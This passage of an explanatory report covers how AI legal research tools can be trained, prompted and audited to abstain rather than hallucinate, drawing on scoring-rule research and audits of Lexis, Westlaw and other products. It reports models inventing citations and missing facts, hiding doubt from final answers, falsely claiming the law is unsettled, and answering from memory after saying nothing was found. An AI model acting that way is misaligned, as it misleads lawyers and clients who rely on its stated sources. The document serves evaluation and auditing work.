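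A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that models also invent references to publications, even though the training text often mentions publications many times. The likely reason is that a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a tool will still need to look up its citations no matter how well a developer trains the model.

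After pretraining, developers adjust the model and compare versions on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular tests in the 2025 paper use this scoring. Suppose two legal research tools both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right. The second tool scores 70% and the first 60%, but the second has also given 30 wrong answers that a lawyer might file.

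The 2026 paper shows how such a test can penalise an improvement. GPT-5 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, then abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered its share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that it also lowered its share of wrong answers from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. The papers don't measure how much developers respond to accuracy rankings, so they give stronger evidence that the incentive exists than that it affects what developers do.

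### Scoring rules that make abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a tool should need before it answers. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Below that, abstaining scores better. Here are the scores of the two imaginary tools under different penalties:

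| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Tool that declines 40 questions | Tool that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the cut-off at 67%. The 2026 version has the correct figure.) The penalty corresponds to k in the k/(k + 1) threshold, so a firm that sets k at 5 could score its tools with a penalty of 5.

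Under the proposal, each test question would also include the penalty for a wrong answer, because the right amount of caution depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Newer models have since replaced all four.

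### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Training with one fixed penalty teaches a model one threshold for abstaining. A tool that serves both an appellate firm and a self-help desk needs to report a probability so that each can apply its own threshold. The developer therefore needs what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which a model scores best by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

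The Brier score is proper. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states q. The expected squared error is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the penalty is simply the gap between the stated confidence and the result, exaggerating pays. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalties are:

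| Stated confidence | Squared gap (Brier) | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model trained on the plain gap would learn to state 100% for every answer more likely right than wrong.

### What each method needs

Developers can act on these ideas by training the model, by changing the prompt, or by leaving the model alone and filtering its answers:

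| Method | What the developer needs | What decides whether to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on failed questions | Questions with known answers, and the ability to train the model | The trained model |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibrated reward | The same, plus more computing power | A threshold on the model's stated confidence |
| Distillation from a decision model | Questions without answers, the decision model's probabilities, and a model to train | A threshold on the new model's probabilities |
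| A prompt that states the penalty | Only access to the prompt | The model's reading of the prompt |
| A conformal threshold | Questions with known answers from the tool's own workload, and a confidence score | A threshold with a statistical guarantee |

### Fine-tuning on questions the model fails

In the simplest training method, the developer runs the model on questions with known answers, keeps each correct answer as a training target, and replaces each wrong one with "I don't know". Further training on these questions and targets, called fine-tuning, should teach the model to decline questions like those it got wrong.

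*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, from November 2026, tried a version of this on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. The training prompts stated a threshold of 50% or 90%. On each of 2,276 trivia questions, the model was trained to answer only if an estimate of the original model's chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at a 30% threshold, which it had not seen in training, but it answered only 17%.

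The model's abstention was also easy to undo. At a 75% threshold it answered about 1% of questions, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. Training with four thresholds instead of two made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same line still undid the abstention. The method worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, although that result came from a single training run. Users at a law firm will type instructions like the one about short replies all the time, so a developer should include such instructions in the training examples.

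The training may also teach a model which questions tend to be hard, rather than which ones it can answer. OLMo 3 apparently learned this, because after training on its own failures it chose which questions to decline no better than a version trained on a different model's failures. In law, such a model would miss some of the worst errors, because a question about a famous case that a court has just overruled looks easy.

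### Reinforcement learning with a calibrated reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. Developers have widely used this method to teach models to reason step by step, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring has the same problem as standard tests, because abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

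*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that had no proper answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, the subject of much of their training. If a problem lacked a necessary fact, they often made one up. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

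These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the AI grader that identified abstentions matched human labels only 88% of the time. But in the more recent *UtilityBench* results, longer reasoning also made GPT-5.6 Luna decline fewer unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

Reasoning itself may not be the cause. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the reasoning and changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence figure q, and receives:

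reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the model states its true probability p, its expected reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, would fail here because their penalty has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of about −0.19. A deliberately absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would receive exactly 0, so the model would learn to give absurd answers to hard questions. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

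Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering required two of those paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. Compared with the ordinary reward, the new reward lowered the model's accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% and its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward. An average error of 21 points still makes the stated confidence too unreliable for a threshold of 83% or 91%.

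TypeSafe trains its decision model Jev with a related approach, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to Demir, this approach rewards probabilities that match outcomes rather than answers people prefer. TypeSafe keeps the details private, but an open imitation uses strictly proper scoring rules. In Demir's test, Jev's calibration error was 0.056, though it chose the right option only 64% of the time when some questions had no correct holding.

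### Copying a decision model onto a local one

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service. They can instead use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. A firm can collect the teacher's outputs on published court opinions, train the small model on them, and run it on the firm's own computers.

Demir did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and 10,000 questions about case holdings, some of which had no correct option. One version learned to match Jev's probabilities without seeing any correct answers. Another learned from the correct answers. Each took about 90 minutes to train on one workstation graphics card. The "wrong citations" column follows from the other published figures:

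| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Wrong citations, share of all questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 17% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 19% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 20% | 0.023 |
| Jev (the teacher) | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% | 0.056 |

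The calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's. But the trained model also inherited its teacher's faults. It had nearly the same accuracy and made the same two kinds of error at similar rates.

The untrained model had the lowest wrong-pick rate, 21.8%, because it answered "none" to most questions whether or not that was right. A supplier could advertise that rate as a sign of caution, although the model was useless for the task.

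A firm that has correct answers to train on should probably use them. The version trained on them gave about the same share of wrong citations as the one trained on Jev's probabilities, but it led to 5 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions instead of 17. The extra reviews would be worthwhile only for someone who thinks a wrong citation is about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary review. That figure is uncertain because Demir trained each version only once.

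### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A firm that rents a model through an online service may be able to change only the prompt. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure has unpredictable effects. In tests reported in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), this instruction led GPT-5 mini to answer only 29% of factual questions and Llama-3-8B to answer almost none.

The paper's own prompt asks the model for a confidence figure, states the payoffs and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong, down from 53.3% with no special instructions. Averaged over three models, the prompt separated likely errors from right answers better than a cut-off on stated confidence did, but for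 GPT-5 mini the cut-off did slightly better.

The prompt made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but not as cautious as the stated payoffs required. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means a probability above 70%. Only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, so it must have answered many questions it should have declined.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* studied this problem in twelve versions of four small open models. The prompt stated the threshold and the points for abstaining. In some runs, it also included an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a 75% threshold, that instruction raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without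 it.

The models were also inconsistent. On up to 40% of the questions, one version abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether the twelve versions abstained. Eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, changed their abstention rates by less than 5 points. Larger commercial models may do better, since the four in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues abstained more when the penalty rose. But buyers shouldn't assume that a tool is applying the threshold in its instructions just because it often abstains.

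The format of a question can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models logic problems to mark true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. An irrelevant word in place of "Unknown", such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

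Ling and colleagues conclude that models were abstaining on problems they could solve, because they got about 66% of those problems right once the third option was removed. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since random guessing would get 50% right, and a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain under any penalty above 2. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Some of the doubt was probably real, but whether the models expressed it depended on having a third option.

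The result matters for questions such as "Is the late filing fatal?", which resemble the true-or-false problems more than a choice among five holdings. A developer should test such questions with and without a "cannot determine" option before drawing conclusions from how often a tool picks it.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods use questions with known answers to attach a statistical guarantee to a model's output. The classic version returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a related method for a tool that gives one answer or none. It works with any confidence score, and the model needs no further training:

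1. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, such as 10% of the answers given, and a list of possible thresholds.
2. The model answers a set of labelled questions. The developer records each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
3. For each threshold, the developer counts the answers that would pass and how many of them are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance.
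4. The tool uses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this upper limit within the maximum. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is out of reach.

Suppose a developer tests ten possible thresholds and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. Any of the ten results could be misleading by chance, so the developer divides the 5% risk of error among them, allowing 0.5% for each. At one threshold, 400 answers pass, of which 12 (3%) are wrong. The simpler of the paper's two formulas puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 11%, which is too high for a 10% target. The exact formula puts it at about 6%, which meets the target.

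Strict targets need a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% under the same conditions, a firm would need at least 528 passing answers with no mistakes. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the adjustment for trying several thresholds, so a developer should follow the version in the proof.

The guarantee depends on what statisticians call exchangeability. Here, that means the labelled questions and the future ones come from the same distribution, and the model and its settings stay fixed. If the supplier updated the model, the guarantee would no longer hold.

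A change in the law could also make a confidence threshold unreliable. Suppose a tool's threshold was set using questions about Indian contract law before the 2018 amendment. Afterwards, the tool might give the old answers with the same high confidence, and they would pass the threshold even though they were now wrong. The tool could not detect the problem from its confidence scores, because they need not change.

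A change in the mix of questions can also raise the error rate, even if the law stays the same. Suppose that 3% of the contract answers that pass the threshold are wrong, and 20% of the bankruptcy answers. If nine-tenths of the passing answers concern contracts and the rest bankruptcy, the overall error rate is 4.7%. If the firm takes on more bankruptcy work and the split becomes even, the rate rises to 11.5%. Separate thresholds for each field would help, but setting each one requires labelled questions from that field.

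*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows that a threshold can work badly on questions from a new source, though it used a simpler method without a guarantee. It corrected the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a set from another source. The models answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than if they had abstained on all of them. When the two sets were swapped, the threshold was too cautious, but the models scored no worse than if they had always abstained.

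The guarantee also covers only what the developer counted as an error. If the labels record only whether a cited case exists, a 1% error limit does not cap how often the tool misrepresents what real cases held.

### A training set for legal questions

A legal training set should also cover the gaps that Demir's test left out, namely overruled cases, cases from the wrong jurisdiction and cases that don't exist. Damani and colleagues' method of removing paragraphs suggests how to include them. A developer could start from a question whose controlling authority is known, then change what the model receives. For the question of whether a state's courts enforce a particular lease clause, the versions might be:

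| Version | What the model receives | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority present | The state supreme court's decision on the clause | The rule, with the passage that supports it |
| Authority missing | The same court's decisions on other lease clauses | No decision found on this clause |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Decisions on the clause from two other states | No decision found from this state, with the other two listed as persuasive only |
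| Overruled, both cases present | The old decision and the one that overruled it | The current rule, citing the later decision |
| Overruled, later case missing | The old decision and a citator's warning | No conclusion, and a request for the later decision |
| Non-existent authority | A question that relies on an invented case | The citation leads to a different case, which the answer names |

The scoring has to count "no decision found" as correct in the second and third versions. If the answer key still contained the original rule, the model would be rewarded for reciting it from memory, which the training is meant to stop.

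For each kind of gap, the training set also needs near-identical questions that the model should answer. Otherwise the model may learn to abstain whenever it sees a citator's warning or the name of another state. One such question could be about a point that the later court left untouched, and another could be a request for persuasive authority from other states. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models handle missing information badly in part because their training data contain few examples of it. But a training set made up mostly of gaps would produce a tool like the untrained Qwen3-8B.

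The wording should vary as well. The same question could appear with and without a "cannot determine" option, with a request for a short answer, and inside a longer drafting task. The developer should record the date on which each answer was correct, so that it can find and relabel the affected questions when the law changes. It should also keep some questions out of training to use in setting the threshold.

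Software can produce most of these versions with little work. It can remove a decision from the search results, or use court records to pick cases from other states. To create a non-existent authority, it can attach an invented case name to a real volume and page, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, so that it is clear what the citation actually leads to. Overruled cases are harder because citators' records are incomplete, so a lawyer would have to read both opinions and record which point the later one changed. At 15 minutes a pair, 1,000 pairs would take 250 hours.

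## Auditing whether a tool abstains when it should

Developers can train a model on questions with missing, outdated or invented authorities, and auditors can use the same kinds of questions to test a finished product. An auditor asks the tool questions with known correct responses, including some it should decline to answer, and counts each kind of mistake separately. The best-documented audit of commercial legal research tools did only part of this, but it shows how much work an audit takes and how vendors respond.

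### The Stanford audit

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered the list in March 2024, before the main tests, so that they could not choose questions afterwards to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice material. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, such as whether a later court had overturned a case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

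The researchers read every answer and gave it one of three labels. An accurate answer was correct and its sources supported it, while a hallucinated one was false or misused a source. An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct statement with no citation for its key points. The last column divides the hallucinated answers by the accurate and hallucinated ones together:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
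|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave the fewest complete answers, yet nearly half of those were hallucinated. It searches only a library of practice guides, so it often had nothing relevant to draw on. Declining makes the remaining answers safer only when the tool declines because its answer would probably be wrong, not because its library is small.

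The audit was not designed to measure abstention. Nearly all the questions had an answer, so a refusal usually counted as incomplete. The exception was the false-premise questions, where the researchers accepted a refusal that reported finding no relevant source. They also reworded a few questions to get a more factual reply. The rewording had little effect on the hallucination rates, but an abstention audit has to score the tool's first response.

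Some of the errors were false statements of doubt. Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim, and cited the case that controls the point. Westlaw's tool stated that a Supreme Court opinion did not mention an earlier case, although the Court had expressly relied on it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said a tool might report that Missouri's courts were split on temporary insanity and cite a case that did not support that claim. An auditor therefore has to check "the law is unsettled" and "nothing found" as carefully as any confident answer.

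Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A rule that made the tool abstain when its search returned poor results would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more, because Westlaw's tool often had the right documents but misread them.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI product. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and the company objected that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection was fair, though the company's refusals had caused the problem. Thomson Reuters then granted access,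 and the retest in late May 2024 produced the 33% hallucination rate.

Mike Dahn, who led Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never asked. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* similarly points out that the researchers wrote questions, often containing false statements, to challenge the tools.

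False premises cannot explain most of the result. The tools were most accurate on those questions, and there were only 22 of them. Even if Westlaw's tool had hallucinated on all 22, it would still have hallucinated on about 45 of the other 180, or 25%. Dahn's broader point is stronger, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use, because only the vendors know what customers ask. Both results could be right for the questions each side used, but outsiders can examine only the Stanford set. Answer length may also matter, because a longer answer has more room for at least one error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so an audit should also count errors per claim.

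LexisNexis objected that the researchers had not contacted it, had defined hallucination broadly, and had tested its product before an upgrade in late April 2024. According to Legal Dive, the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but its statement gave no figure. LexisNexis also explained that its product could not validate citations that appeared without a link. A missing link is therefore a useful warning, and an auditor could test it by comparing the error rates of linked and unlinked citations. But a link shows only that the source exists. One answer with a linked citation described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without mentioning that the court in the cited case had struck it down.

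### Tests since 2024

The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025, nor Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025.

The closest successor is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025 the study tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions written with the help of large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. When the products answered, they scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products. On a combined score that also covered sources and style, the products got 74% to 78% and lawyers working without AI got 69%.

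The products rarely reported that they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT and Midpage each did so eight times, Alexi did so twice, and Counsel Stack never did. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a ruling and then answered from memory, which could earn it partial credit. That scoring makes sense for measuring helpfulness, but an abstention audit should count such a reply as an answer.

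These scores cannot show whether the market leaders have improved on the Stanford results, because they include neither Lexis nor Westlaw, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Published averages will be too high if the products that do badly are the ones that drop out.

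More recent tests use longer tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best result on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey rose from about 7% of matters fully completed in May 2026 to 25% in October. In a separate evaluation, the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria. Both figures can be right, because a matter with ten criteria, each met independently 83% of the time, would pass in full about 16% of the time. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's score counts fully completed matters or individual criteria.

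Vendors also test their own tools. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks from the benchmark of its vendor, Thomson Reuters. The tasks may be more realistic than exam questions, but the vendor chose them.

AI tools have clearly become better at legal research since 2024, but there is much less public evidence on whether the most widely used ones decline to answer when they should. Williams also finds that independent evaluations appear slowly and measure different tasks, which makes it hard to track any product over time.

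### Questions with full, partial and no text

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for testing abstention. It uses South Korean fire-safety law, in which one provision often depends on a definition in another. For example, a floor counts as "windowless" if its openings cover no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, but a separate building decree defines how to measure that area. Someone who has only the first provision cannot answer a question about the measurement.

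The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions. They discarded 1,076 questions that were answerable from the first provision alone and 58 that were unanswerable even with both. They gave the remaining 3,395 to five models with no text, with both provisions, and with only the first. When a model had only the first provision, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered from the information given.

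| Model | No text: correct | Both provisions: correct | First provision only: correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

Qwen3-32B was slightly better than GPT-4o when it had all the information it needed, but it answered 46% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. An ordinary accuracy test would have ranked Qwen3-32B above GPT-4o, which is the wrong order for a user whose database has gaps.

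Some of those answers may have been correct statements of law, since the models got more than half the questions right when given no text. Counting them as failures is still reasonable for a tool that has to show its source. The study is also limited because GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it wrote, the models are no longer current, and the published scores do not separate needless abstentions from wrong choices when both provisions were present.

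Chae and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models further on legal text. Both models became more accurate when given both provisions and when given neither, but worse at declining when one was missing. A vendor that adapts a model to law should therefore repeat the abstention test afterwards.

### Building and running an audit

A court or firm could build its own questions in matched sets, so that the point of law stays the same and only the available evidence changes. The Korean rule on floor area would give four:

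| Question type | What the tool receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Both provisions | Measure to the centrelines of the walls, citing the building decree |
| Answer removed | Neither provision | No rule found in the sources searched |
| False premise | Both provisions, and a question asking why the law measures to the outer face of the walls | It does not; it measures to the centrelines |
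| Part of the text | Only the provision on windowless floors | The definition is in the building decree, which the tool does not have |

An outside auditor cannot delete a case from Westlaw or Lexis, but some products let the user restrict a search by jurisdiction, so the auditor can exclude the court that decided the point. If a product accepts uploads, the auditor can have it work from a closed set of documents. The auditor can also ask questions that no court in the chosen state has decided, though a lawyer must first confirm that none has.

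The audit itself then has six steps:

1. Write down the tasks to test, the definition of an error and the highest acceptable error rate before seeing any answers.
2. Have two lawyers agree on the right response to each question, and on the date it was correct.
3. Ask each question in a new conversation, and repeat some of them to see how much the replies vary. Vals AI submitted every question at least three times.
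4. Save the full reply, with the date, the product version and the sources shown.
5. Remove the product's name and have two people score each reply separately.
6. Report the results for each question type before combining them.

The scorers should check more than whether the source exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. For example, an appeal ruling on when a judge may dismiss a claim before trial might not support the same statement about a verdict.

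A reply to a question with an available answer can be right, wrong or a needless abstention. When no answer is available, the reply is either a correct abstention or a wrong answer. Merging these results into one score would hide the errors that matter, because a tool could raise its average by declining every question that has no available answer. If the tool declines but gives a false reason, such as a nonexistent split between courts, the scorer should record an error.

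### Plotting errors against the share of questions answered

If the tool gives a confidence figure, the auditor can calculate what would happen at several thresholds. Here is an invented audit with 200 questions that have an available answer and 100 that do not:

| Lowest confidence at which the tool answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
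| No minimum | 300 of 300 (100%) | 130 of 300 (43%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| 70% | 210 of 300 (70%) | 55 of 210 (26%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| 90% | 130 of 300 (43%) | 14 of 130 (11%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

An auditor can plot the tool's error rate on the questions it answers against the share of questions it answers. If the error rate falls steeply as the tool answers fewer questions, the tool's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. If it stays flat, abstaining only makes the tool less useful. The position of the line depends on how many unanswerable questions the auditor included, so comparing two products requires testing both on the same set.

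A product with no confidence figure gives a single point, made up of the share of questions it answered and the share of those answers that were wrong. In the Stanford audit, counting only complete answers, Lexis+ AI answered 82% of questions and got 21% of those wrong. Westlaw's tool answered 75% and got 44% wrong, and Ask Practical Law AI answered 38% and got about 47% wrong. Lexis+ AI answered more questions and was wrong less often when it did, so no choice of threshold or penalty would have ranked either of the other two above it on those questions.

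### How many questions an audit needs

A tool that makes errors on 34 of 200 questions has a measured error rate of 17%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 200) = 0.17 ± 0.052

The true rate on questions of this kind could therefore plausibly be from about 12% to 22%. If a later version scored 12%, the change could easily be due to chance. An auditor would need about 775 questions in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 17% to 12%. Fewer would be enough if both versions answered the same questions.

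A tool can make no errors on a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. One error in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so a test of only 50 questions would give a bound of about 6%.

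Audits are usually least reliable for small groups of questions. A tool that makes no errors on 22 false-premise questions could still have a true error rate of almost 13%. In Vals AI's test, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions covering more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 such questions. That result justifies testing these questions again, but the sample is too small to measure the weakness precisely.

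These intervals account only for random variation in which questions the auditor picked. They leave out scoring mistakes, and in the Stanford audit a fourth reviewer agreed with the original label on 41 of 48 answers. They are also calculated as if the questions were independent, but ten questions about one overruled case provide much less information than ten about different cases.

### What a single test misses

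The vendor may change the model without telling anyone. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during their study and could not tell whether the cause was the underlying model or the vendor's own software. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 in 2024. In July 2026, *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) announced that Westlaw's owner would soon launch its own model, so an old test may describe a very different product from the one now sold under the same name.

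A buyer can look for such changes by running the same hidden questions every month and after each announced update. Suppose 12 answers have gone from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the buyer would have good reason to investigate. The questions have to stay secret because a vendor that saw them could fix those answers without fixing the general problem. Magesh and colleagues held back half of their dataset for a similar reason.

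An audit needs new questions when the law changes. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two sets of standards in 2022, and Chae and colleagues found that commercial search engines still often ranked outdated pages highest. After an important ruling or amendment, an auditor could ask the tool about it the next day, a week later and a month later. Until the database includes the change, the tool should give the date its coverage ends and not present the old rule as current.

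A tool with a good average score can also cover some jurisdictions poorly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that legal databases advertise AI surveys of the law in all 50 US states but publish few technical details about them. On the one question in Vals AI's test that called for such a survey, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. A firm that practises in three states should write most of its test questions about those states.

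Users may also keep pressing after a tool declines to answer. Vals AI's test included no follow-up prompts, but another public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* described getting a wrong section of Washington's code from ChatGPT and then "babysitting it" until it found the right one. The same persistence could lead a tool to answer a question it had rightly declined. Auditors should therefore follow some abstentions by asking for a best guess, or for a reply of only a few words, and record whether the tool then invents an answer. Das and colleagues also varied the kind of user, which matters for a tool that serves both lawyers and the public.

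If the tool refers questions to people, the audit has to check where those questions go. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested how well 23 models work as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services. A tenant given the wrong office's phone number may miss an eviction hearing even if the tool explained the law accurately.

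### Logs and samples from real use

Test questions cannot cover everything users ask, so a court or firm should also inspect real replies. When lawyers use software to search large collections of electronic documents for evidence, they can check a random sample of the documents it rejected to estimate how much it missed. A firm could likewise review 50 random answers and 20 random abstentions each month. The abstentions need their own sample because nobody complains to a court when the tool gives no answer.

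That review depends on what the system records. The log should keep the same details as the record attached to each draft, such as the searches and the sources a person opened, even when the tool declines to answer. It should also contain:

- the exact wording, the time and any search filters
- the version of the model, the product and its instructions
- every document the search returned and the passages the model received
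- the confidence figure and threshold, if there are any, and whether the tool answered, abstained or deferred
- the person or office that received a deferred question, and when they dealt with it
- any correction the user made

The passages the model received are especially valuable for an audit. The products in the Stanford audit listed the documents they had found but not which parts the model had received, so when Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, the researchers could not tell whether the search or the model had failed.

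These logs may contain client secrets, so they need the same protection as the record attached to a draft. A judge's questions could also reveal the likely outcome of a pending case. The court or firm should limit how long it keeps the logs and give an outside auditor only the sample needed, with names removed.

### Who should run the audit, and what to do without access

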